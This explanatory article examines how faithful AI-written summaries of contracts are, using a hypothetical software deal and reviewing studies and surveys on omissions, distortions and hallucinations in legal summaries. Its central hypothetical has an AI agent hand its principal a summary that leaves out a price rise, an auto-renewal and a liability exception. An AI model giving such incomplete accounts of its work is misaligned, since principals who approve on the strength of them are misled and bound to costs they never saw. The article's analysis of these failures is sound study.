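# Faithfulness of AI-generated summaries of contracts and legal documents

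## What a contract summary is and why people approve on the strength of one

A contract summary is a short, plain-language account of a contract that helps someone decide whether to accept it. Lawyers and purchasing staff wrote these summaries for busy executives long before computers could. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write them too, in seconds and at almost no cost.

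The source document is the contract or other legal text being summarised, and the principal is the person or organisation it will bind. An agent, human or AI, may negotiate the deal without the principal, then come back with a summary and ask for approval. But signing the contract ordinarily binds the principal to its terms, including any that the summary got wrong or left out.

In a hypothetical deal, a buyer's AI agent negotiates a three-year software agreement. The price is $120,000 for the first year and rises 7% a year. The agreement renews for a fourth year unless the buyer cancels 90 days before the end. It caps liability at 12 months' fees, except as stated in section 14.3. The agent then sends the buyer this summary: "Three years at $120,000 a year, liability capped at 12 months' fees."

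A buyer who approves the agreement on the strength of this twelve-word summary will pay more than expected, may pay for a year the summary never mentioned, and will misunderstand how the liability cap works. The summary sounds fine, and most of its words have some basis in the agreement. Its three problems are easier to understand with some knowledge of how a contract fits together.

### The parts of a contract

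Commercial contracts usually name the parties first and then define their terms. A defined term is a word, often capitalized, that has a special meaning within the contract. The liability cap in the software agreement is 12 months of "Fees", so its size depends on whether "Fees" covers only the subscription or also training and support. It also depends on which 12 months are counted, since the fees are $120,000 in the first year and $137,388 in the third. Someone who skips the definitions can misread a clause that looks clear.

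Most of the body of a contract sets out duties and rights. For example, the buyer must pay by a certain date, the supplier must keep the software running, and either side may end the agreement if the other breaks it. "Shall" and "must" normally create a duty, while "may" leaves a choice. If a summary turns "the supplier may issue a refund" into "the supplier issues refunds", the buyer will count on a right that the contract does not contain.

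Qualifiers are words that limit a term, such as "except", "subject to" and "to the extent permitted by law". They often contain a cross-reference to another clause that the reader has to find, as in "except as stated in section 14.3". Schedules (some drafters call them exhibits or annexes) are at the back and contain whatever changes from deal to deal, such as price tables, service levels and rules for handling data. They normally bind the parties as much as the body does, but a tired reader tends to reach them last or not at all.

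All these pieces operate together as one set of rules, and page order doesn't determine which rule prevails, so a clause on page 31 can reverse one on page 6. Sometimes the earlier clause contains a warning, as the cap does with its "except", but not always. If the drafter had left that exception out of the cap and instead begun section 14.3 with "Notwithstanding any limit on liability in this agreement", the legal effect would be much the same, but someone reading the cap would have no reason to look further. Many contracts also include a clause that ranks the documents, so that a schedule overrides the body where they conflict, or the other way round.

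Exceptions to a liability cap commonly apply to things like leaks of confidential data or claims that the software infringes somebody else's patent. Whether such an exception helps or hurts the buyer depends on whose liability it uncaps. If it uncaps the supplier's, the buyer can recover the full loss in the cases that tend to be expensive. If the cap also protects the buyer and the exception removes that protection, the buyer's own liability in those cases is unlimited. A reader can't tell which applies from the summary, because it doesn't indicate that section 14.3 exists.

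### How a language model writes the summary

The software first converts the document to plain text. For a scanned contract, this requires character recognition, which introduces its own errors. The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives them to the model with an instruction such as "summarise this agreement for the buyer". The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the contract, the instruction and the summary so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the summary, and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete.

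That loop never compares a finished sentence with the contract. The contract affects the output only by making some continuations more probable than others. "$120,000 a year" is a very common kind of phrase, and the agreement does contain the figure $120,000, so a model might plausibly produce it. Developers can add a separate step to check the result.

When a contract is longer than the model can take in at once, or when a developer wants to save money, the software may split the contract into pieces, have the model summarise each piece, and then have it summarise the summaries. If the split falls between the liability cap and section 14.3, the model has to summarise the cap without the section it refers to. The model can keep or omit the reference, but it cannot explain what the section says.

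An extractive summary copies sentences from the source document, while a rewritten summary, which researchers call "abstractive", consists of new sentences. Chatbots rewrite unless the user tells them otherwise.

Extraction can't invent anything if the copying is exact, and the reader can search the contract to find the same words. But it can still mislead by leaving things out. A summary might copy "The Fee for the first year is $120,000" exactly and omit the next sentence, which contains the 7% rise. Extraction also leaves the legal language as hard to read as it was, which rather defeats the purpose of a summary for most people.

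A summary that rewrites a contract can include useful information that the contract doesn't state. The most useful figure for this buyer is probably the total price over three years, which has to be calculated from the first-year price and the rate of increase. But a model that rewrites can also produce "$120,000 a year", a price that no one agreed to. Rewriting is also harder to check than copying, because the reader has to judge whether the paraphrase keeps the legal effect of the original instead of just searching for the same words.

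Some products combine the two by linking a rewritten answer to the clause behind it. According to Briefly's *Docusign's AI will now help you understand what you're signing*, a digest of a Fast Company report, the signature company Docusign demonstrated this on a residential lease. The tool listed the rental period, the rent and who pays for which utilities, and its answers to further questions, such as those about pet fees, linked to highlighted passages. This is a second-hand account of a company's own demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how well such links work in practice. The links should make a wrong answer easier to catch, but they can't help much if the summary omits a clause and the signer doesn't think to ask about it.

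### Naming the errors, and counting them

The fee in the software agreement rises by 7% each year, and the figures below are calculated assuming the same rise in the renewal year.

| Year | Fee under the agreement | Fee a reader would infer from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 2 | $128,400 | $120,000 |
| 3 | $137,388 | $120,000 |
| Total for three years | $385,788 | $360,000 |
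| 4, unless the buyer cancels in time | $147,005 | nothing |

So the three years cost $25,788 more than the $360,000 that the principal thought they were approving when they read the summary. If the buyer also misses the cancellation deadline, the total rises to $532,793, which is 48% more than the principal expected. The deadline is easy to miss because, for an agreement that starts on 1 January 2027, it falls at the beginning of October 2029, nearly three years after anybody last looked at the summary.

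These are material terms, meaning they could change a reasonable principal's decision to accept the contract. A summary can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness, or the reverse. Faithfulness is the degree to which the summary contains only what the source document supports and keeps that document's legal effect. Completeness is whether the summary includes the material terms.

"$120,000 a year" is a distortion, meaning a statement that has a source clause but changes its legal effect. The agreement's price clause sets $120,000 for one year only. The missing renewal is an omission, meaning a material term, or a condition on one, that the summary leaves out. The cap without its exception is also an omission under this definition. But an unqualified "liability capped at 12 months' fees" is false whenever section 14.3 applies, so another careful grader could reasonably call it a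 distortion.

A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the source document supports. The example summary has none, but it would if the agent had added "the supplier guarantees 99.9% uptime" and the agreement contained no promise about uptime. Readers can be certain that a statement is a hallucination only by searching the whole contract, because there is no clause to check it against.

Framing, by contrast, is the choice of wording, order and emphasis among true statements. "The price rises by a fixed 7% a year, so you can budget for it" and "by the third year you will be paying $17,388 more than in the first" both describe this agreement correctly, but a buyer would probably feel differently after reading each one.

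Researchers turn these errors into scores to compare summaries or tools. Precision is the share of the summary's statements that the standard of comparison confirms. Recall is the share of the required content that the summary includes. Both need a standard, so suppose a lawyer reads the software agreement and lists four things the buyer has to know: the length of the term, the price with its yearly rise, the renewal with its deadline, and the cap with its exception.

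The summary makes three statements, about the term, the price and the cap. A strict grader accepts only "three years", which gives a precision of one in three and a recall of one in four. A lenient grader also accepts the cap, despite the missing exception, which raises the scores to two in three and two in four. If the lawyer had split the same list into seven smaller items (term, first-year price, yearly rise, renewal, deadline, cap, exception), the summary would cover three of the seven, or 43%.

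The same twelve words therefore score from 25% to 50% on recall, depending on how somebody drew up the list and how generously they marked it. A published percentage means very little without its marking rules. Recall and precision also need to be read together, because a summary that said only "The term is three years" would have perfect precision and be useless. Unless somebody adds weights, both measures count the renewal the same as any other item, though missing it costs $147,005.

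### Approval on a summary already happens

Showing people a summary when they sign has become an ordinary product feature. On 13 January 2026, Docusign (2026) announced that people who receive an agreement through its electronic-signature service could see an AI-written summary of its key terms on the signing screen. They can also type questions, such as "What happens if I need to cancel?", and get an answer without searching through the text. The feature started in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Docusign has since extended it worldwide to all English-language envelopes, its term for packages of documents sent out for signature.

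The account that sends the agreement switches on the summary feature, not the signer, as Rodrigues (2026) explained to customers in *Trainer Tip* in August. Rodrigues, who works for Docusign, recommended the feature for long or standard contracts such as non-disclosure agreements, HR forms and leases, partly because it improves completion rates. Many people sign such contracts without a lawyer. Adobe offers a similar feature in Acrobat Sign, but it generates the summary only after the agreement has been sent, so the sender can't review it beforehand and the signer may read a summary that no human on either side has checked.

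Docusign backed its launch with a survey of 1,000 Americans who regularly review or sign contracts, which ran on the OnePulse polling service in December 2025. Nearly 60% said they had agreed to terms they didn't fully understand. Complex contracts left 29% frustrated and 19% anxious about missing details. Nearly 75% thought they would feel more confident with a plain-English AI summary. Docusign was selling such summaries at the time, so it had a commercial interest in these results.

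The 75% figure calls for the most caution because it measures how confident people expect to feel, which needn't reflect how well they'd understand the contract. The buyer in the software example would feel confident too. Docusign also reports that only 2% of signers skip or skim their agreements, but that figure is self-reported, and few people like to admit to skimming. In Windows Central's *Would you trust AI to read a contract before you signed?*, the reviewer found it hard to imagine people using the tool for anything other than avoiding the text, and wondered whether hesitation before signing was such a bad thing. That is one journalist's hunch, but Docusign's launch material can't be used to test it because it gives no count of signers who read the summary and never opened the agreement.

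Independent figures on how many people use AI to summarise contracts are hard to find, though figures on general AI use are easy to find. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results. In April, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 30% of American adult citizens had used AI to summarise text and another 29% would consider it. Some of those texts must have been contracts, but the poll doesn't show how many.

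*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a British survey of 3,287 people, conducted by the law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233, or 16.3%, had used a chatbot for help with it. Some wanted legal language in simpler words, and one pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for a normal-person version. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, but these people already had a dispute. Someone deciding whether to accept a lease on their phone has much less reason to look for a second source.

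Lawyers use the tools more than the public does. The State Bar of Texas (2026) found that 62% of Texas attorneys used AI, up from 30% in 2024, though most commonly for legal research. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly, and lists contract review among the uses with double-digit growth. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that 73% of the legal professionals who use generative AI use it to summarise documents of all kinds. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

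The figures specific to contracts come from companies with a commercial interest in legal technology. *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026), from FTI Consulting, a consultancy with a legal-technology business, reports that 83% of respondents were using or experimenting with generative AI for summarisation, and 63% were using or experimenting with it to identify contract clauses. LegalOn, which makes AI for legal teams, polled 452 in-house legal professionals in December 2025, according to Policarpio's *AI Adoption in Contract Review Doubles Year-Over-Year* (2026). Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Contract AI Use Accelerating* (2026) reports the main result, that 52% of in-house teams were using or evaluating AI for contract review. Both sets of figures overstate actual use because they include respondents who were only experimenting with AI or evaluating it. The direction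 is believable because the independent surveys show the same one, but the exact levels are much less reliable.

A lawyer can check an AI summary by reading section 14.3 of the contract, but the colleague who approves the purchase often understands little of that section. In-house lawyers seem well aware of this. *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments*, a 2025 survey of 657 in-house lawyers and their colleagues by Everlaw, another legal-software vendor, found that 70% of the US respondents worried about non-lawyers relying on generative AI for legal guidance or decisions.

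Some people would hand over the negotiation as well. In another YouGov poll, 28% of Americans said they would definitely or probably let an AI negotiate the price of a major purchase with no human oversight. A buyer who had negotiated the software price in person would remember the 7% and notice that the summary leaves it out, but one who had left the negotiation to an agent would have to open the contract to find it.

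## Deciding which terms the summary must contain

A summary can't keep everything in the contract, so someone has to decide which terms it must contain before anyone can judge whether it has left out something important. The twelve-word summary of the software agreement got a recall score only because a hypothetical lawyer had listed what the buyer had to know.

Which terms a summary must contain depends on who will read it. A buyer needs to know about an automatic renewal because missing the cancellation deadline could mean another bill, while the supplier would receive that income and has little reason to worry about the deadline. Whoever writes the summary can choose the terms that seem important, lawyers or a trained model can rank clauses by their importance to one party, or the person who requested it can set a checklist in advance. For some consumer contracts, the law already specifies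 which terms to include.

### Leaving the choice to the writer

A prompt such as "summarise this agreement for the buyer" specifies the reader but not which terms to include, so the model chooses them. Volunteers were making such choices by hand well before chatbots. In *Plain English Summarization of Contracts*, Manor and Li (2019) used the volunteers' work to set out the task for computers. They built 446 pairs of contract sections and plain-English summaries from TL;DRLegal and TOS;DR, two websites where volunteers explain terms of service, privacy policies and similar documents without being required to have legal training.

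TL;DRLegal supplied 84 pairs from nine documents, including the Pokémon GO terms. TOS;DR supplied 421 passages from 122 companies, with up to three summaries of each. Manor, who had drafted contracts professionally for three years, read them and kept the most informative summary of each passage if any was good enough, which left 361 pairs. (The two counts add up to 445, one short of the stated total.) Most of the summaries Manor rejected were repeats, but 24 contained opinions that the text didn't support, and 20 named the topic of a clause without giving its content. A summary such as "This section covers termination" doesn't tell a reader how to end the contract.

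The original sections average 106 words and the summaries 17. In the summaries, 41.4% of the words and 92.3% of the four-word sequences don't appear in the original. Readability formulas, which are based on word and sentence length, give the originals a reading age of about 19 and the summaries about 13. Programs that copy sentences did badly. The best scored about 24 on ROUGE, a 0-to-100 measure of the words shared with the human summary, compared with 44 on news articles. Picking sentences at random from the legal text scored only two points lower than the best program. These programs are outdated, but the difference between legal text and a readable summary hasn't changed.

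The pairs also show what volunteers leave out when they have no list of required terms. Facebook's 2013 terms let the company use members' names, pictures and content in connection with advertising without paying them. In the same passage, Facebook promised to respect members' audience settings and not to give their content to advertisers without consent. The volunteer summarized this as "Facebook can use any of your stuff for any reason they want", omitting both promises. A Reddit passage about sharing data with service providers excludes advertisers, but the summary that Manor and Li judged best mentions only "third parties". A model graded against these summaries would score higher if it made the same omissions.

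Models choose more consistently than volunteers, but they don't necessarily choose what the reader needs. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, by having them summarise medical abstracts, passages from research papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 200 words down to 10. What remains in the shortest summaries is presumably what the model treats as most important. Each model kept almost the same priorities from one run to the next, with a correlation of 0.98. But when 18 experts rated the importance of the same content, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the models' priorities, compared with 0.22 for random selection.

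Asking a model what it considers important didn't help much either, because the models' stated ratings correlated at only 0.33 with what they put in their summaries. None of the texts were contracts, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also warn that the experts' ratings may differ from what they would write in a summary themselves. They advise telling the model explicitly what has priority, which seems sound for contracts too.

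### Ranking clauses for one party

*What to Read in a Contract?* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version of the task in which each party gets its own summary. The team, from the University of Maryland and Adobe, started with 3,300 sentences from 11 leases that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An earlier project had labelled the sentences as obligations, entitlements or prohibitions for the tenant or the landlord, but the team also needed to know how important each sentence was.

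The researchers first asked lawyers to rate sentences from 0 to 5, but this failed because the same sentence sometimes got scores two or more points apart when the sentences came in pairs. They then switched to comparisons. A lawyer saw four sentences from one lease and the name of a party, then picked the most and least important sentences for that party. If the lawyer picks A as the most important and D as the least, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. These two choices settle five of the six comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. Three lawyers took part, and two of them judged each of the 4,950 sets of four.

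The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, then turned these comparisons into one score per sentence. It assumes that the chance of sentence i beating sentence j is s_i / (s_i + s_j), where s is a sentence's score, and it finds the scores that best fit the lawyers' choices. A sentence with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 three times out of four. From the scores the team derived 293,368 ordered pairs of sentences. The lawyers made 9,900 choices, which settle at most 49,500 comparisons, and the model inferred the rest.

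The team deliberately left "importance" undefined and asked the lawyers to rely on their experience. The lawyers said they considered how large a liability was and how likely it was to arise. They ranked a blanket indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, possibly without limit, above the cost of alterations. Their rankings also differed by party. For tenants, they ranked prohibitions above entitlements in about 61% of the pairs containing one of each, while for landlords they ranked entitlements higher in 56%.

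The resulting system, ContraSum, uses RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. The model sorts the sentences of a lease into a party's obligations, entitlements and prohibitions, then compares sentences in pairs and predicts which one matters more to that party. These predictions were right for about 70% of pairs, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. ContraSum then uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the predictions into a ranking, and copies up to ten of the top-ranked sentences in each category into the summary.

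To test the summaries automatically, the team compared them with reference summaries built from the lawyers' own rankings. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the right sentences come near the top. With references that contained 15% of the sentences, the results were:

| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.141 |
| LexRank, which favours sentences that resemble many others | 0.165 |
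| ContraSum | 0.262 |
| ContraSum, given the correct category for every sentence | 0.431 |
| The lawyers' ranking, with the system's own categories | 0.614 |

LexRank, which picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the lease, barely beat random choice, so similarity is evidently a poor measure of importance. ContraSum did better, but sorting errors greatly reduced its performance.

Two legal experts also rated 16 summaries of two leases. On a scale equivalent to 5 points, they gave ContraSum 3.50 overall, LexRank 3.06 and random selection 2.94. Oddly, the summaries built from the lawyers' own rankings got only 3.06. With two judges and two leases, I'd treat these results as a hint at most. Random selection also scored almost 3, which suggests that the ratings hardly separated good summaries from bad ones.

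Ranking single sentences can produce an incomplete or repetitive summary, and a better model wouldn't fix this. Sancheti and colleagues' sample summary for one tenant includes the charge for late rent and a duty to control odours, but not the rent or the length of the lease. The system discards sentences that define terms or name neither party, and it assesses each remaining sentence separately. In the software agreement, it would drop the definition of "Fees" and could copy the liability cap without section 14.3. It also has no rule against choosing ten sentences on the same subject.

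### How far experts agree

The failed rating scale points to the more basic difficulty that lawyers disagree about what is important. To measure this, Sancheti and colleagues split the lawyers' choices in half and used each half to rank the sentences. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.66, which they call moderate to high. They also noticed that the lawyers' judgments of importance varied with their years of experience.

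Experts agree much more on what a clause is about than on whether it is fair. In *Annotation and Classification of Relevant Clauses in Terms-and-Conditions Contracts* (2024), two experts in contract law sorted clauses into categories and reached a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023), people with over five years' experience of carrying out contracts judged whether sentences were fair and reached a kappa of 0.64.

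A shared list doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) had reviewers check ten procurement contracts against a playbook, a set of standards that a contract should meet. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is complete consistency (the figures aren't comparable with kappa). Outsourced reviewers scored 1, junior lawyers 0.77 and senior lawyers 0.72, so the most experienced group agreed least. The researchers worked for Onit, a legal-software vendor, but this result doesn't help sell its software.

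In *CASESUMM*, a Qeios preprint by Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025), law students read US Supreme Court opinions and ranked five summaries of each, judging separately how well they included relevant information and how well they left out irrelevant information. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one summary, and a specially trained version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote another. The other three came from the publisher Westlaw, the website Oyez and the Court itself, where a staff attorney writes the official summary and the Justices approve it.

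The students consistently ranked GPT-4 Turbo's summaries highly on both counts. The official summaries did no better than the models' except on factual accuracy. Westlaw's summaries, which run to about 150 words regardless of the opinion's length, ranked below average for including what was relevant. The study covers only 57 readings of 33 opinions, by students rather than practising lawyers, and gives no figure for how much the students agreed. It can't show how a lawyer would weigh a missing contract term. But if some readers disagree with what even a summary approved by the Justices includes, a single lawyer's summary of a contract is an unreliable standard for grading others.

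### What a checklist gains and loses

With a checklist, people decide which terms matter before anyone writes the summary. For *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with legal researchers on a 26-item checklist for summaries of court cases, which took more than ten hours of expert time. To grade a summary, software extracts the summary's content on each item, does the same for an expert's summary, and compares the two item by item. The grader only has to judge whether each item, such as the remedy the claimant wants, is present and correct, not whether the summary is good overall.

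A summary can look complete because it has an entry for every required term and still be mostly wrong, so the presence of entries and their accuracy need separate checks. Across the benchmark's 11 tasks, most of them outside law, the models produced an entry for over 67% of the items. Yet the best model, from early 2025 or before, averaged only 26.8% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

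For contracts, *CUAD* (2021) offers a starting point. It lists 41 kinds of clause that lawyers pay particular attention to in a review, which together make up about 10% of a contract on average. Few buyers will read about all 41 before approving a purchase, so someone has to shorten the list by deciding which of them matter most.

A fixed list can leave out a clause that matters. If the software agreement doubled the fee when another company bought the buyer, a summary could report every listed item correctly and never mention the increase. The problem is common in court cases. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) found facts outside the 26-item list in 78% of expert summaries. A supplier who knows the buyer's list also knows which unwelcome terms it would miss.

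Letting the model look for unusual clauses only partly solves the problem. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 categories of legal risk and found that they did significantly worse on less common or longer clauses. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid clauses from contracts and asked models to predict their content. Accuracy settled near 60% when the hidden clause reversed a legal or market default, and legal training led human readers to favour the standard term as well. Predicting a hidden clause is harder than summarising a visible one, so the 60% figure doesn't apply to summaries, but the result suggests that finding unusual clauses requires a deliberate search.

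A sensible compromise is a checklist of the terms a buyer can anticipate, plus an open question: "What else in this contract would surprise someone buying business software?" Anyone can mark the checklist, but only someone who has read the whole contract can judge the answer to the question.

### Eight items for the software agreement

This list is for the buyer, and the supplier's version is beside it. If the agreement has no term on an item, the summary should include that fact, so that the buyer can tell whether the agreement lacks the term or the summary left it out.

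| Item | What the buyer's summary must report | What changes for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and term | The software, the permitted users, and the start and end dates | Almost nothing |
| 2. Price | $120,000 in the first year, rising 7% a year, for a total of $385,788 over three years, plus any extra charges | Adds payment dates and any right of the buyer to withhold payment |
| 3. Renewal | A fourth year at $147,005 unless the buyer cancels 90 days before the end, with the calendar date | Adds whether the supplier can also refuse to renew |
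| 4. Early exit | Whether the buyer can leave early, on what notice and with what refund | Becomes the income at risk if the buyer leaves, and the supplier's own right to leave |
| 5. Service | Promised uptime and support, and the compensation for failures | Becomes the most the supplier could owe, and what excuses a failure |
| 6. Liability | The cap, the meaning of "Fees", and each exception in section 14.3 with whose liability it uncaps | Uses the same clauses, but puts the supplier's uncapped liability first |
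| 7. Indemnities | Which outside claims the supplier will pay for, and which the buyer must | Puts the claims that the supplier must pay for first |
| 8. Data | Who may use the buyer's data, who pays after a leak, and how the buyer gets the data back | Becomes the supplier's security duties and any right to use the data |

Each item requires details, because a reader learns very little from knowing only that a clause exists. *ACORD* (2025), a collection of contract clauses for research on legal drafting, includes rights to end an agreement without giving a reason on two weeks', 60 days' and 120 days' notice. The summary "Either side may terminate on notice" would be true of all three but would leave out the notice period.

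The twelve-word summary mentions the term, the price and the cap from this list but gives none of them in full. The list is debatable. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) includes insurance, audits and assignment (the transfer of a contract to someone else) among the clauses worth comparing with a company's standard template. This list omits all three for brevity, but a buyer who expects to sell the business should add assignment.

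The supplier can reuse the first item nearly word for word, but the others need new details, a new order or both. Renewal is the easiest to misjudge because it brings an extra year of income, but only the buyer can stop it under the agreement as described. If the supplier's costs rise faster than 7% a year, it could have to provide a fourth year at a loss.

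## False and altered statements

A summary can cover all eight items on the buyer's list and still be wrong about several of them. The guarantee of 99.9% uptime is a hallucination if the software agreement contains no such promise. It is a distortion if the agreement does promise 99.9% each month but excludes up to eight hours of scheduled maintenance from the calculation, and the summary leaves out that exclusion. With the exclusion, the software can be down for about 8 hours and 43 minutes in a 30-day month, an uptime of 98.8%, without any breach.

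Distorted promises are harder to catch than invented ones because the contract contains a clause that resembles them. A reader who looks one up finds a familiar detail, such as "99.9%", and will probably stop reading there. If the promise was invented, the reader finds no such clause and has reason to doubt the summary.

### Invented content

Some of the clearest examples of invented content come from summaries of court judgments by models that are now old. In 2023, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh had several models summarise 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments for *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs*, then closely examined the sentences that seemed not to match the judgments. Legal-LED, a small model trained on US securities cases, made the worst errors. It summarised a 1961 Indian tax case as a judgment that a federal court in New York had entered in September 2019. In a contempt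 of court case, it added breaches of two American securities laws.

The researchers think the model was reproducing names it had seen in training. After further training on 7,030 Indian judgments, it stopped inserting the names of American courts. The researchers didn't see this kind of error from the two general-purpose models in the test, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time).

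Those models made mistakes that had some basis in the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo reported that four people were guilty of contempt, but they were the lawyers for the accused. Text-davinci-003 mistook Deoria, a place, for a language. Another small model, Legal-Pegasus, named one firm as both the buyer and the seller in a sale.

The error closest to a contract problem concerned export licences. The buyer of goods sold "free on board" ordinarily has to obtain the licence, but a court had once put that duty on the sellers in a special case. Legal-Pegasus's summary stated both as plain rules in consecutive sentences, without saying that one was an exception. Although their content came from the judgment, a trader who relied on these sentences wouldn't know who had to get the licence.

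### How plain language changes the legal effect

The export-licence summary was wrong because it dropped the relationship between two statements. Contract summaries can be wrong in several other ways while staying close to a clause's wording.

A summary can alter a contract's meaning by replacing a term of art, a phrase with a settled legal meaning, with an inexact everyday phrase. "Neither party is liable for consequential damages" excludes liability for, roughly, losses that arise from the injured party's particular circumstances, such as the profit on a resale that fell through. Arbel and Becher (2025), in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, had language models simplify consumer contracts. According to a machine-made digest of the study on Arbel's website, "consequential" damages became "follow-on" damages. A reader could easily take "follow-on" damages to mean any loss that comes after a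 breach, and would have trouble looking the phrase up.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark for testing how well models reason about contracts, has a category for contracts whose terms depart from their legally recognised definitions. Such departures can make a contract unenforceable. If a summary makes the same change, the contract itself is unaffected, and only people who rely on the summary are misled.

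Summaries can also change a clause's meaning by replacing "may" with "will." If "The supplier may suspend access if an invoice is more than 30 days overdue" becomes "The supplier will suspend access if you pay late," the summary presents a choice as a certainty and omits the 30-day threshold. This error overstates the risk to the customer. The error in the refund example is worse for the reader because it turns an option into a promise. Amazon's terms, as Arbel's digest describes them, give the company a right to remove or edit what users post, but no obligation to do so. Summarizing them as "Amazon removes illegal posts" would also turn an option into a promise.

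A summary can mislead by repeating a defined term without its definition. Suppose the software agreement defines "Fees" as the subscription charges that the buyer has paid in the 12 months before a claim, and the buyer pays $10,000 a month. If the software fails after three payments, the liability cap is $30,000. A buyer who reads "liability capped at 12 months' fees" in the ordinary sense will expect up to $120,000.

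Summaries can similarly drop the conditions attached to a number. The clause "Either party may terminate on 30 days' notice if the other commits a material breach and fails to remedy it" allows only the victim of an unremedied breach to leave. Shortened to "You can leave on 30 days' notice", it appears to allow termination for any reason. The number, unit and topic are still correct, but a buyer who believes the summary will think they can end a $385,788 commitment whenever they want.

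A model may also "correct" a term that looks wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) includes a scheme for classifying summaries of documents that contain false claims. One label is for summaries that silently replace the false claim with a different one, as when the document contains "2+2=5" and the summary says that a study confirmed "2+2=4". Another is for summaries that report the claim as written and add a clearly separate note that it may be inaccurate.

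A contract term can look like a mistake, even though it isn't true or false in the way a sum is. If a typing error put the software agreement's cancellation notice at 900 days instead of 90, the buyer would have to cancel within about the first six and a half months of a three-year term. A summary that gave the notice as "90 days" would probably reflect what both sides meant, but not what the buyer was about to sign. The buyer needs to see "900 days, which looks like a mistake for 90" so that the term can be corrected before signing. The hidden-clause test in *Generative Gap Filling* gives some indirect reason to expect that AI summaries will tend to substitute the usual term.

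### Arbel and Becher's test of consumer contracts

Arbel, of the University of Alabama, and Becher, of Victoria University of Wellington, studied whether language models could serve as "smart readers" for people who never read standard contracts. Their chapter came out in a Cambridge handbook in February 2025, but a draft dates from June 2023, and the models are from that period, including Claude-001, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT-Turbo and GPT-4. The digest on Arbel's website has the most detail on individual clauses, but it refers readers to the full paper for the authoritative text, so its finer points call for some caution.

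The two professors tested whole agreements and policies from companies such as Netflix and Google, then looked at selected clauses. They revised their prompt repeatedly until it specified simpler language and a shorter text that kept all the information and the necessary legal concepts. Those aims conflict unless most of the original is padding. The models of the time couldn't process a long contract at once, so the team built a tool that split the text into chunks.

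The contracts became much shorter, but the reported reduction differs between versions of the study. The abstract of the 2023 draft by Arbel and Becher says the length fell by 66.9% and the reading time by 14 minutes and 41 seconds. Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses* reproduces another version of the abstract, which gives a 49% reduction. In the digest, the simplified texts are about 30% of the original length, and the average reading time falls from 20 minutes and 45 seconds to 6 minutes and 6 seconds. The models also varied widely in how much they cut when given similar prompts.

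The 2023 abstract describes turning college-level texts into ones that fifth-grade students can read. According to the digest, this was the result for the best model, Claude-001, which lowered the reading level by 5.6 school grades to 5.4. The average improvement across the models was only 1.47 grades, and some models made the contracts harder to read despite their instructions. The number of difficult words, meaning those not on a standard list of familiar words, fell by 61% on average.

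For the clause-by-clause test, the professors picked terms that matter to consumers and had GPT-4 simplify them.

| Clause | Fault in the simplified version | Change in length or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal: changes to the agreement | Could suggest that changes are entirely one-sided, though they take effect only if the company communicates them | 26% fewer words, down to eighth-grade level |
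| Wall Street Journal: arbitration | Makes arbitration less prominent, alters two legal terms and omits a right to complain to government agencies | From doctoral to eighth-grade level |
| Airbnb: data from third parties | Omits friend lists and could mislead about background checks and insurers | 50% fewer words, from college to sixth- or seventh-grade level |
| Netflix: cancellation and refunds | Turns a limited refusal of refunds into an absolute one | 16% fewer words, down to sixth- or seventh-grade level |
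| Amazon: content that users post | Omits some restrictions and makes serious promises by the user sound casual | Much easier to read |
| Amazon: risk of loss | Doesn't make clear who loses if delivery fails | Slightly easier to read |
| Yahoo: sharing of user data | None that the digest records, though the original was itself hard to follow | Much easier to read |
| Spotify: limits on liability | Replaces legal terms with inexact phrases | Slightly longer, but with better readability scores |

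The Wall Street Journal's arbitration clause sends most disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, with exceptions for intellectual property and small claims. Subscribers give up jury trials and class actions. GPT-4's simplified version changed the meaning of "intellectual property" and of "equitable relief", which covers non-monetary remedies such as an order to stop doing something. It also left out the customer's right to complain to a state or federal agency. A subscriber with a billing complaint could read this version and conclude that arbitration was the only option outside court, when a letter to a regulator might have been cheaper.

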